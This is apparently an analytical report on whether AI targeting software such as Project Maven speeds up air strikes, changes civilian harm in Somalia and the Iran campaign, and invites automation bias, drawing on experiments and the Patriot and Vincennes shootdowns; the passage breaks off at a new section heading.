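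The pace of strikes depends not only on software but also on aircraft, bombs, tankers, crews and how well the enemy's air defences still work. Chomsky's *Operation Epic Fury* reports that the White House counted more than 10,200 air sorties in the campaign. With the same software and half the aircraft, the total would have been much lower.

The number of targets struck per day also depends on preparation. Armed forces keep files on an opponent's bases, radars and command posts for years, and a force that hits 1,000 targets on its first day must have had most of them on file. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that more than 4,000 of the 13,000 were "dynamic" targets, which emerged during the fighting, according to LatestLY. Staff had therefore planned strikes on up to 9,000 in advance, though they may have done some of that planning during the war. For those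 targets, the number struck per day is weak evidence of how long it took to find, check or approve them.

The pace of targeting fell during the campaign. The Department of War's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* lists about 6,000 targets in the first 13 days, roughly 460 a day. The remaining 7,000 took 25 days, or 280 a day. A slowdown would be expected if commanders began with a long prepared list, but a shortage of worthwhile targets would also cause one.

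The 4,000 dynamic targets, about 105 a day, are the better test of the software because staff had to find and approve them under time pressure. Judging Maven's contribution would require knowing how long each target took from detection to strike, how many got away, and how a similar headquarters performed without the platform. The Pentagon instead released figures on use. Classified use rose 89 per cent from one month to the next, and at one point users went through about 20 billion tokens (short pieces of text that a language model reads or writes) in a day. The Pentagon declined to give Breaking Defense specific examples of the results. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to officials, the system identified top-priority targets and helped choose weapons, but heavy use doesn't show whether, or by how much, it sped up decisions.

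If two people had each spent an hour carefully checking every target, 342 targets a day would have required 684 person-hours a day, or 57 people working 12-hour shifts. The 1,000 targets on the first day would have required 2,000 person-hours, or 167 people. The United States can find that many analysts. It could also have checked the prepared targets before the war and then only confirmed that nothing had changed.

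A cell of 20 could not properly check 342 targets a day. If its members worked 12-hour shifts with no other duties, they would have 240 person-hours a day, enough for each pair to spend 21 minutes on a target. At that rate, a military can use the software to shrink its targeting staff, or keep the staff and check each target properly, but it cannot do both. The public accounts do not give the time people spent on each target in Iran, and this calculation does not show whether AI made the strikes more accurate.

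### Does speed leave more time to think?

Supporters of decision support have a good reply to worries about haste, which is that software can do the slow clerical work and leave people more time for judgement. Captain Dennis Williams, a Canadian participant in DASH 3, said that handing more of the work to AI would let people concentrate on "the human aspects of warfare". Stanley likewise described machines doing the fast processing while a person weighs the context and the law.

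In some cases, faster software must give an officer more time to decide. If a missile launcher will drive away in an hour and staff spend 40 minutes gathering the reports, the officer has 20 minutes to decide. Software that gathers them in five minutes leaves the officer 55. Because the enemy sets the deadline, every minute saved on gathering reports is available for checking them. The officer gets the extra 35 minutes only if nobody uses them to send another target.

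An Air Force experiment in May 2026 gives some idea of how people use the time software saves them when they are free to choose. The experiment linked three tools, which identified objects, matched them with forces and produced courses of action. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* reports that Captain Adam Sochia, an air battle manager, said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking a week earlier, and finished five or six in that time with the software. Each now took about ten minutes. The team used the time it saved to do more taskings, though it could have done one and spent the other 40 minutes looking for mistakes in it.

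This is one officer's account of a simulation, and the Air Force was still analysing the data. Perhaps ten minutes with the software included as much thought as an hour without it, if looking things up had taken the other 50 minutes. Elizabeth Frost of the Air Force Research Laboratory said after a later DASH experiment that a well-designed team of people and machines can "free up an operator's cognitive resources". Henley's official report, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, gives no figures showing how the operators used those resources.

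Researchers could test this fairly easily. They would give the same number of taskings to a group with the software and a group without it, and plant errors in some of the plans. They would record how long people examined each plan and how many errors they caught. If the group with the software spent longer examining the plans and caught more errors, the argument would hold. The published DASH results include no such test, although the organisers already record how operators carry out each run.

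Until someone does it, armed forces' own goals are the best guide to where the saved time will go. The Army wants 1,000 decisions an hour. The British review lists speed of decision-making among the yearly measures of its new force. But in a crisis between nuclear powers, a slower decision may be safer, and even in an ordinary air campaign, a commander could prepare each strike in ten minutes and take forty more to check it. Under the Pentagon's strategy, that commander's unit would report a worse cycle time than one that skipped the check.

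## Does AI make strikes more accurate and protect civilians?

No public evidence shows that AI has made air strikes safer for civilians. The most detailed figures come from Somalia, where recorded civilian deaths tripled in the two years after Project Maven's software arrived. But the United States had loosened its rules for strikes there nine months before the software arrived, so the figures do not show whether the software increased or reduced civilian deaths.

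### The case for better information

The argument for AI starts from errors that militaries already make. Margulies (2025) writes in *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict* that the US military has admitted that inaccurate or incomplete information led to several operations that may have killed civilians. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, says in Pirate Wires' *How the Military Is Using Palantir* that people who watch drone footage for 16 hours a day "get tired, they get distracted, they miss things".

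Some supporters also argue from the history of guided weapons. *V-2 Rockets, Teslas, and Iran*, by Van Roo, reports that these weapons made up 9 per cent of the ordnance dropped in the 1991 Gulf War but scored 75 per cent of the successful hits. Van Roo expects AI's precision to save lives too, but concedes that civilian casualty ratios "tell a messier story". The analogy is weaker than it looks. Guidance makes a bomb more likely to land where somebody aimed it, whereas targeting software affects where they aim, so an accurate bomb can still hit the wrong house.

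Palantir has made civilian protection a large part of its public case. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (November 2026) links this emphasis to the company's challenge in a divided Washington. That month, a Palantir spokesperson called Maven's technology "critical" to protecting civilians in war.

### Recognition, legal judgement and forecasts of harm

This argument runs together three tasks: recognising an object, judging whether it is a lawful target, and predicting who else a strike will hurt.

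Image software can recognise a man with a rifle, but the image does not show whether it is lawful to attack him, since he could be a fighter, a policeman or a farmer guarding his animals. The ICRC lists police among the people a biased system could endanger, because they carry weapons legitimately. Predicting collateral damage (harm to civilians and their property) requires different information, such as who is in the next building and what its walls are made of. A legal study, *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, lists proposing targets and calculating collateral damage as separate functions.

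In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, retired US brigadier general Houston Cantwell recalls flying an F-16 above an Army convoy in Afghanistan in 2010 when the convoy came under fire from a town. The rules allowed him to bomb the firing positions, but he held back because the bombs would also have destroyed nearby buildings and the enemy fire did not seem to be hurting anyone. A gunship with more suitable weapons arrived 15 minutes later. Cantwell could already see the firing positions, so better image recognition would not have helped him decide.

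Palantir's most specific tool for protecting civilians, the Collateral Concern Check, is meant to help forecast harm. It searches a circle around a proposed target for schools, hospitals, homes and other places where civilians may be. The search always covers the no-strike list, but because that list can be out of date, Palantir suggests adding phone locations, recent photographs and reports from aid workers. AI can scan this material for signs of civilians, and a user confirms or rejects what it finds. The customer sets the radius, chooses any data to search beyond the no-strike list and decides how many checks each target must pass.

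This could clearly help, since staff working by hand don't have time to read so much. Whether it reduces harm depends on what the commander would have done without it. Suppose a commander is considering strikes on 100 houses, 30 of which have civilians inside. The software finds the civilians in 21 of the 30 and raises no false alarms. That leaves 79 houses that appear to have no civilians inside, although 9 of them do.

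- A commander who would have bombed all 100 now hits 9 occupied houses instead of 30.
- A commander whose rules demanded near certainty would have bombed none, and now hits 9 instead of none.

If the phone network is down and the software finds civilians in only 9 of the 30 occupied houses, the number that look empty rises to 21, but the screen looks as clear as before.

The case of the cautious commander is realistic. David Deptula, a retired lieutenant general who led air operations early in the Afghan war, told the magazine that policy restrictions, rather than a lack of intelligence or technology, had limited decisions there. Planners told him in 2015 that approving a target in Syria could take more than 45 days, which he attributed to rules requiring certainty of zero collateral damage for some targets. The magazine presents the software's assurances as a possible way to avoid such delays.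 This would be a military gain, but it would come from carrying out strikes that caution had previously delayed.

An unnamed Pentagon official told the magazine that using speed to one's advantage brings "a much higher risk for civilians". The ICRC cites US Army guidance on "tactical patience", meaning slowing down, as a way to reduce civilian casualties. Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, a non-profit group, thinks AI could improve militaries' record, for instance by modelling damage to water or power supplies more accurately. She also sees a tension between the speed AI offers and the need to study who is near a target.

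### How accurate is Maven's image recognition?

Maven's first product searched video from ScanEagle, a small reconnaissance drone. A week after combat trials began in December 2017, it identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 per cent accuracy, according to a Defense One report cited in Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* gives far lower figures for the first generation of models in new terrain with uncertain conditions, with detection accuracy below 30 per cent and at times below 10 per cent, according to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026).

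Both sets of figures could be right, because image recognition is less accurate on unfamiliar scenes and, as the soldiers Probasco's team interviewed had noticed, when the weather changes. Stanley says the early models could detect cars and people, and that the project stalled because the military still worked with whiteboards, PowerPoint and paper. Stanley's account may have been true for familiar scenes, but it is hard to reconcile with an accuracy of 10 per cent on others.

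None of these accounts says whether accuracy means the share of real vehicles found or the share of labels that were right. Wrong labels probably endanger civilians more than missed vehicles do.

These figures describe software that is almost nine years old, and image recognition has improved a great deal since. CSIS writes that the platform's performance has "improved dramatically" since 2024 but gives no accuracy figure. Neither the Pentagon nor Palantir appears to have published newer accuracy figures.

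### The vehicle at Barisha

In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, a farm labourer named Barakat was riding home from an olive press with two friends. Most US surveillance was focused on the compound. According to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. *Maven's dawn* draws on Manson's book for the software's role. Helicopters killed Barakat's friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, and Barakat lost his right arm.

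The US military rejected his claim of harm. It opened a second review after an investigation by the broadcaster NPR, but never released the results.

If this account is right, the image recognition correctly found a vehicle that people had overlooked. The most important decision was whether the men inside were a threat, and the public accounts do not show what the commander knew about them. Without the software, perhaps nobody would have attacked the vehicle. One case is not enough to establish how often this happens, but it does show that finding more objects can put more civilians in danger when judgements about who is there do not also improve.

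### Somalia before and after Maven

Maven reached Baledogle, an airbase used by US special forces in Somalia, in December 2017, when the United States was fighting the Islamist group al-Shabaab there. Engineers had already trained Maven's models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia, so the very low figures for new terrain may not apply there. Colin Carroll, who led the software's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars.

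Shabibi's analysis, published on 18 November 2026 by the monitoring group Airwars and the news site The Intercept, compares the two years before Maven's arrival with the two years after. The first two rows and the last row of this table give the figures as Bot Mutiny summarises them. The third row is derived from the first two.

| | Two years before | Two years after | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
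| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 times |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 | 3.2 times |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 times |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 | At least 1.4 times |

Most of the rise in civilian deaths came from the rise in strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The larger number of strikes therefore accounts for roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the increase in deaths per strike accounts for the other 19.

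The change in the share of harmful strikes could be due to chance. If the fractions represent 9 of 64 strikes and 31 of 153, a gap at least that large would occur about one time in four even if the underlying risk had stayed the same.

Shabibi's Intercept version, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), names factors other than AI and calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role across enough cases, since the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. It mainly concludes that there is no evidence for the advocates' claim that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The data support that conclusion but do not show that AI caused the rise in civilian deaths, which a reader might infer from the headline.

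Looser rules are the most obvious rival explanation. The Intercept (2020) reported that in March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", which removed a requirement of near certainty that a strike would not injure or kill civilians. Previously, US forces could generally target suspected al-Shabaab members only if they posed a threat to the United States. The new directive let them kill anyone they deemed a member, with less consultation between agencies, according to The Nation's *Inside the Secretive US Air Campaign In Somalia*. Officers lower in the chain of command could also approve strikes.

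The timing of the increase in strikes fits the change of rules better than the introduction of the software. In a January 2018 article preserved in Airwars' *Civilian Casualties* archive, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism counted at least 161 US strikes in Yemen and Somalia in Trump's first year, more than triple the year before. Amnesty International's *The Hidden US War in Somalia* (2019) dates the sharp increase in Somalia to the March directive. By Amnesty's count, US forces carried out 34 strikes there in the remaining nine months of 2017, or 3.8 a month. US Africa Command (AFRICOM) reported 47 for 2018, Maven's first full year, or 3.9 a month. The pace under the new rules was therefore almost the same with the software as without it.

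The pace of strikes rose again in early 2019, and AFRICOM had reported 28 by March. The command attributed the increase to Somali forces getting better at gathering information and developing targets, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties* (2019). Maven may also have contributed, since it was designed to find more targets, but no public evidence separates its effect from that of the Somali forces.

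The change of rules also distorts the comparison of harm per strike. Shabibi's earlier period mixes about 15 months under the strict rules with nine under the loose ones, while the later period falls entirely under the loose ones. The average risk would probably have risen even without Maven. A fairer test would compare the nine months under the loose rules without Maven with the two years that followed, but those nine months had only about 34 strikes, so the result could easily be due to chance.

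### What would settle the question

To judge whether AI makes strikes more accurate or protects civilians, researchers would need a record of each strike. The record would have to show whether software first flagged the target, what label and score the software gave it, what other intelligence the staff had, how long they spent checking the target, and how many civilians they expected the strike to harm. The number of strikes that used AI in Somalia, Iraq and Syria remains classified.

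They would also need a comparison group, because harm can rise even where the software helps. Suppose commanders loosen the rules everywhere at once. At bases that also receive the software, the share of strikes that harm civilians goes from 15 to 20 per cent. At similar bases without it, the share goes from 15 to 24 per cent. Harm is up everywhere, yet the software has probably prevented it in about 4 strikes out of every 100. A simple before-and-after comparison at the first set of bases would suggest the opposite. (Even this design fails if commanders save the software for the hardest cases.)

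Researchers would need about 900 strikes with the software and 900 without it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 20 to 15 per cent at the usual standard of statistical significance. Somalia had 217 strikes in four years. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026) reports that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in the Iran war. That leaves hardly any strikes without it for comparison. The Pentagon could still compare targets that the software found with targets that analysts already had on file. The software could also be tested without putting anyone at risk, by running it on archived video from past strikes whose victims are known and counting how many of the civilians it detects.

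Finally, someone other than the attacker has to count the dead. If software wrongly labels a man as a fighter and the attacker relies on the same label after killing him, it will record him as a fighter and the strike as a success. Klare notes that the White House said all 13,000 targets in Iran were legitimate military ones, while The New York Times and others documented destroyed civilian sites.

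Outside counts have weaknesses too. *Back Again* (2023), a study from UCLA's Promise Institute, found 329 likely US air strikes on al-Shabaab and al-Qaeda in Airwars' Somalia data, but AFRICOM had claimed only 245 of them. Some entries are thinly sourced. For an October 2018 strike in El Adde that reportedly wounded a woman and several children, Airwars lists one source for the strike and grades the civilian harm "contested". But official counts have been far too low to use alone. In 2020 Airwars estimated that civilian deaths in Somalia could be as much as 6,800 per cent higher than AFRICOM asserted, according to Somaliland Current's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties*.

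Detailed outside records give officials specific claims to confirm or deny. In a 2026 report required by Congress, the Pentagon accepted that two strikes in Yemen in 2025 had killed more than 140 civilians. Airwars had already documented that campaign strike by strike, as it describes in *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). In June 2026, Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* called on governments to develop common practices for auditing military AI and reviewing operations afterwards. In Somalia, by contrast, AFRICOM stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025, and it had carried out at least 104 strikes in 2026 by the start of December, according to DeCamp's *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (2026).

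## What is automation bias, and what causes it?

Automation bias is relying on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants. Since the 1990s, psychologists have measured how often people catch mistakes made by cockpit aids, medical software and other machines, and have found that people miss many of them, even when the right answer is on the same screen. No published data show how prone Maven's users are to this bias. In the deadliest military case in this literature, however, the crew of a US cruiser mistakenly shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 even though the machine's data were correct.

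### Too much reliance and too little

An omission error means missing a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when an analyst overlooks a missile launcher because Maven put no box around it. A commission error means acting on a machine's wrong advice, such as confirming the label "launcher" on a water tanker whose hoses are visible in the picture. Commission errors are the obvious danger in targeting, but omission errors can also kill civilians. If a software search finds no schools near a target, staff may not look for one themselves.

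Algorithm aversion is the opposite fault of rejecting machine advice that is right or more reliable than the alternative. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) point out in *What is Human in Judgment* that people may do this even when they have evidence that the machine is more reliable.

Calibrated reliance means relying on a system as much as its accuracy in the task at hand warrants. Sometimes complete reliance is warranted. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, who must keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier. The flight computer sets the angle more reliably than even an elite pilot, and manual corrections make a crash more likely. But its reliability at launch is no reason to trust a computer equally to identify targets.

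### The flight-simulator experiment

*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, is the founding study of automation bias. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), it was the first to directly compare cockpit tasks done with and without a computer's help.

In an experiment described in *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, eighty students worked at a simple flight simulator. Each used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving circle, watched four gauges for readings in the red, and pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half of them also had an automated aid, which announced events and told them what to do. Each student faced 100 events over eight trials. The aid gave no message for six events and a wrong instruction for another six. The experimenters warned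 the students that the aid could fail, and told them that the gauges and the map were always right.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Events missed, of the 6 the aid did not announce | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | – |
| Correct responses, of 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The aid made students much worse at noticing the events it failed to announce. On average, they followed about two-thirds of its six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six. But the last row shows that the students still did better with the aid than without it, because it was usually right.

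The aid was right on 88 of the 100 events, so a student who always obeyed it would have scored 88. The human supervisors therefore added less than one correct response per hundred.

The students over-relied on the aid even though they underestimated its reliability. On average they guessed that it announced 81 per cent of events, when it actually announced 94 per cent.

Professionals show a similar gap between what they say about a machine and how they use it. Aviation Today describes a simulation in which pilots saw a false engine-fire warning on their display. The experimenters had reminded them that they could check five other signs of fire. Virtually all of the pilots shut the engine down, but in a questionnaire afterwards they said that the warning alone was not enough and that leaving the engine running would be safer. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues report in *Automation Bias* that some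 pilots in this line of research also "remembered" confirming signs that had not been there. Operators may therefore tell an inquiry that they remember checking a warning when they did not check it.

A student in a simulator loses nothing by getting a gauge wrong, so the exact percentages probably don't carry over to a headquarters. But later studies have found large effects among people doing their own jobs. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 experiments with 19,774 participants. In one, by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read mammograms with AI scores. Experience reduced the effect of wrong scores but didn't remove it. When the score was wrong, the accuracy of the least experienced radiologists fell from 80 to 20 per cent, and that of the most experienced fell from 82 to 46 per cent.

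Three of the reviewed studies found no automation bias. In one, about whether to end teachers' contracts, participants followed the algorithm selectively and were more willing to act on a low score when the teacher had a Moroccan-sounding name. Selective reliance would still be a risk in targeting, because an officer who already suspects a man may accept a high score without checking it, even without a general tendency to obey computers.

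### Why people stop checking

People have limited attention and move it away from whatever seems to be under control. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found that people monitor automation poorly when manual tasks compete for their attention. Skitka's students had to work the joystick continuously, but so did the students without the aid, who missed only 3 per cent of the events in question. Being busy therefore cannot be the whole explanation, and the aid also gave the students who had it a reason to look at the gauges less.

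Although the aid saved them attention, students who had it tracked the circle no better than those without it and rated the work as equally difficult. Supporters of military decision support expect officers to put the attention it saves to good use, but this result shows that a machine can take over part of a job without people doing the rest any better. The result comes from only one task, and a dull one.

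Workload contributes to automation bias even when a person has only one task. Romeo and Conti cite an earlier review by Lyell and Coiera, which linked the bias more closely to mental load than to multitasking. Time pressure also contributes. In an experiment by Cao and colleagues, people who had less time to decide after seeing the AI's suggestion followed it more closely, although they resisted it better on a spatial-reasoning task.

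Checking also costs effort, and the harder it is, the more people trust the machine without checking. In the simulator, a check took one glance at a gauge. An analyst who doubts one of Maven's detections may need to find an older photograph, or ask another unit to divert a drone. If people skip the glance, they will probably skip the phone call too. In a study of hiring software by Kupfer and colleagues, people who examined the AI's recommendations more thoroughly made better decisions, and people whose screens condensed the data examined them less. (Condensing the data did not measurably harm their decisions, so less checking does not always mean worse results.)

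Shared responsibility is another possible cause. People tend to work less hard in a group than alone, and Skitka's team suspected that people treat a computer as a member of the group. The students who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" made more errors of both kinds. Mosier and colleagues found that pilots who felt accountable for their performance double-checked more and made fewer errors. But when the researchers tried to make pilots feel accountable, the pilots' performance did not change significantly. Perhaps careful people simply feel more accountable, and the feeling itself does not improve their checking.

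Adding a second person did not help significantly either. Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. Across both groups, crews missed an average of 1.85 of the six events that the aid failed to announce, or 31 per cent. If two people each missed 31 per cent of events independently, both would miss the same event only about 10 per cent of the time. The co-pilots also had arithmetic problems to do, so they were not watching full time, but neither are most second checkers. In the chain of approval for a strike, the analyst, the officer and the pilot count as three checks only if each looks at the evidence instead of assuming that the others have.

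### How much does a reviewer add?

A reviewer can correct a machine's errors but can also introduce new ones, by overturning outputs that were right. Let *e* be the machine's error rate, *d* the share of its errors that the reviewer catches and corrects, and *o* the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overturns. The error rate after review, *E*, is then

*E* = *e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*o*

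The first term is the machine errors that get through, and the second is the errors the reviewer adds.

In an invented example, a machine is wrong 5 per cent of the time, and a reviewer catches 40 per cent of its errors but wrongly overturns 2 per cent of its correct outputs. In 1,000 outputs, the machine makes 50 errors. The reviewer catches 20 of them, misses 30, and wrongly overturns 19 of the 950 correct outputs. That leaves 49 errors, so *E* is 4.9 per cent, only slightly lower than the 5 per cent error rate without review.

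The simulator results fit the same pattern. The aid was wrong on 12 of 100 events. The students avoided 5.64 of those 12 errors (*d* = 47 per cent) but got 4.97 of the 88 events that the aid got right wrong themselves (*o* = 5.6 per cent). This makes *E* 11.3 per cent, compared with 12 per cent for the aid alone. The true figure may be slightly higher, because Skitka counted any response to an unannounced event as an avoided error, even if the response was incorrect.

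The formula treats all errors alike, which is its main weakness for military use. Suppose the 1,000 outputs are proposed targets, and every machine error is a civilian house. The review has cut the number of houses that forces would bomb from 50 to 30, but it has also spared 19 real targets. Most people would call that a large improvement, although *E* hardly changed. A commander therefore needs to know *d* and *o* separately.

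Review reduces total errors only if the reviewer corrects more outputs than he or she spoils, which means that *d* must exceed *o*(1 − *e*)/*e*. In the next table, the invented reviewer is the same and only the machine changes.

| Machine's error rate (illustrative) | Error rate after review | Share of errors the reviewer must catch to break even |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 13.6% | 8% |
| 5% | 4.9% | 38% |
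| 1% | 2.6% | Impossible |

This reviewer more than doubles the errors of the most accurate machine. That machine produces 99 correct outputs for every wrong one, so even a reviewer who caught every error would add more errors than they removed if they overturned 2 per cent of the correct outputs.

### Why people watch an accurate machine less closely

In the table, the reviewer is assumed to be equally careful with every machine, but people adjust to what they see. In an influential 1997 paper, Parasuraman and Riley listed a machine's reliability and consistency among the factors that affect how well people monitor it. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin quote a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make significantly more automation-bias errors with a machine that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. This is evidence about consistency as much as accuracy,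 because people may stay alert when they can see that a machine is sometimes less accurate.

Some of this relaxation is sensible. Suppose a proper check takes five minutes and always catches an error if there is one. If the machine is wrong 20 per cent of the time, a reviewer finds an error for every 25 minutes of checking, on average. If it is wrong 1 per cent of the time, finding each error takes more than eight hours. That much checking is not worthwhile for most office work, but it is for a strike on a house. There, however, the reviewer has to do the checking, while the people in the house are harmed if an error is missed.

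Some automation bias comes from habit. Before the first fatal US crash involving Tesla's Autopilot in 2016, Tesla's president, Jon McNeill, tried the system and wrote in an email that he "got so comfortable" with it that he missed his exits while reading messages. He presumably knew the system's limits better than most drivers. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), cites this as an example of bias in the user.

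A more accurate machine can make the final result worse if its reviewer becomes much less vigilant. Suppose one machine is wrong 10 per cent of the time and its reviewer catches 80 per cent of the errors, so 2 per cent of all outputs are uncaught errors. A second machine is wrong only 4 per cent of the time, but its reviewer checks less carefully and catches only 40 per cent of the errors, so uncaught errors rise to 2.4 per cent of all outputs.

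There is a limit to this, however. If reviewers already miss more than half of a machine's errors, as Skitka's students did (they missed 53 per cent), then halving its error rate must reduce the number that get through, even if the reviewers stop looking altogether. With reviewers like these, a better machine is nearly always worth having, but they can't be relied on to catch its errors. The remaining errors may also be harder to spot. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin note that current AI tends to fail by producing plausible but false outputs rather than by breaking down obviously.

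### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people, according to a U.S. Army statement. The Arms Control Association says Patriots destroyed nine Iraqi missiles, so two of the eleven targets they hit were friendly aircraft. A report by the U.S. Army Research Laboratory gives the same proportion, 18 per cent of engagements, and calls it unacceptable.

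Kahn and colleagues at CSET write that in some of the incidents the Patriot was only in semi-automatic mode. A person confirmed an attack on an aircraft that the system had misidentified. In the formula, this was a failure of *d*.

The Army had done much to encourage operators' trust in the Patriot. Its 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default because a ballistic missile leaves very little time to decide. Critics found that Army training relied on rote drills and gave operators little practice in using judgement. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), operators had spent 12 years training mainly against ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the sky had "atrophied". The Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War gave them another reason to trust it.

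The official review by the Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, also criticised the equipment. According to SpaceNews, it concluded that the Patriots had too much autonomy, that the systems for telling friend from foe performed poorly, and that the Patriot's radar data could not be combined with data from other sensors. This makes the Patriot a less clear example of automation bias than it may seem. Skitka's students had accurate gauges, whereas a Patriot operator who doubted an identification had far less to check it against. A more sceptical operator with the same screen might still have got it wrong.

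### The Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas. The ship carried Aegis, an air-defence system that, like Patriot, tracks aircraft and guides missiles. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people.

The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the crew of the USS Vincennes had misinterpreted the Aegis data on the aircraft's altitude, speed and bearing, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*. The airliner was climbing slowly in a civilian air corridor, but the crew concluded that it was descending towards them at the speed of a fighter. The Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight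 655* reports that the data tapes show the aircraft's transponder sending a Mode III signal throughout, but people aboard the cruiser reported a Mode II code that they associated with Iranian F-14s.

The first official account repeated the crew's version. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, announced that the aircraft had been diving, that it had been flying at more than 500 miles an hour, and that it had been outside its normal corridor. Fogarty's report contradicted all three claims, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

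Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis had identified the aircraft as civilian and that the crew did not seem to recognise this. The press accounts of the inquiry support the narrower claim that Aegis measured the flight correctly. Climbing slowly in an air corridor is strong evidence that an aircraft is an airliner, but somebody still had to draw that conclusion. A Mode III signal would not have settled the matter, because military aircraft use that mode too.

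The 2026 study by Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin goes further and treats the case as an example of algorithm aversion, in which the crew "rejected" the system's output. But a person has to take in advice before rejecting it, and the inquiry's findings suggest that the crew misread or misreported the numbers. The case still counts towards *o* in the formula, since people replaced correct data with a wrong judgement. The remedy would be different, though, because teaching the crew to trust Aegis more would have done little good if they believed that it was showing a diving fighter.

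### User, design and organisation

Kahn and colleagues sort the causes of automation bias into three groups: the user's knowledge and confidence, the design of the system and its screens, and the organisation's rules, training and habits.

In the *Vincennes* case, the most visible causes lie with the users. They were in a gun battle, they had intelligence warnings of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another US ship, the *Stark*, the year before. People in that position may see the attack they expect. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*, Crowe said that the captain never received the clear evidence he thought he needed to establish that the aircraft was not part of the attack. On that reasoning, the aircraft was a target until somebody proved otherwise, which a confused crew under time pressure could hardly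 have done.

Bad design can hide correct information from a well-trained user. The CSET study's example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice caused inconsistent speed readings, the autopilot shut off, and the crew stalled the aircraft. A stall warning sounded, but with so many other alerts that the pilots could not work out what was happening. They also had little practice handling such trouble by hand, because the automation normally prevented it.

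At the organisational level, Kahn and colleagues contrast the Army, which favoured the machine's decisions, with the Navy, which favoured people's. The Army's preference is well documented, but the evidence for the Navy's is weaker. They quote a training manual which warns that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft may malfunction, but it dates from 1991, so it cannot show what the Navy had taught the crew of the *Vincennes* by 1988. The manual also instructs sailors who are short of time and have no correct reply to assume that the contact is an enemy, so favouring human judgement did not mean being cautious. With so few incidents, 15 years apart and in very different battles, nobody can tell how much the two services' policies contributed.

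The three groups also overlap. A Patriot operator's weak grasp of the air traffic, which could be classed as a fault in the user, came from 12 years of Army training. The poor identification equipment was a design fault, but the Army had kept using it. In a passage quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*, the Defense Science Board called the underlying problem "not exactly a surprise" and said it was puzzled that the deficiency had never attracted enough support for a robust fix.

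## How prone are soldiers and officers to automation bias?

In the few experiments on military personnel, automation bias has been weaker than critics of military AI expected. West Point cadets followed wrong AI advice less than half as often as comparable civilians, and Israeli personnel were less willing to approve strikes when a machine proposed them. But in a simulated drone mission, people usually abandoned their own judgement when a robot disagreed with them, even though its answers were random. Much of the difference is probably due to how easily people could check the advice. None of these experiments tested officers doing their real jobs.

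### A little knowledge of AI

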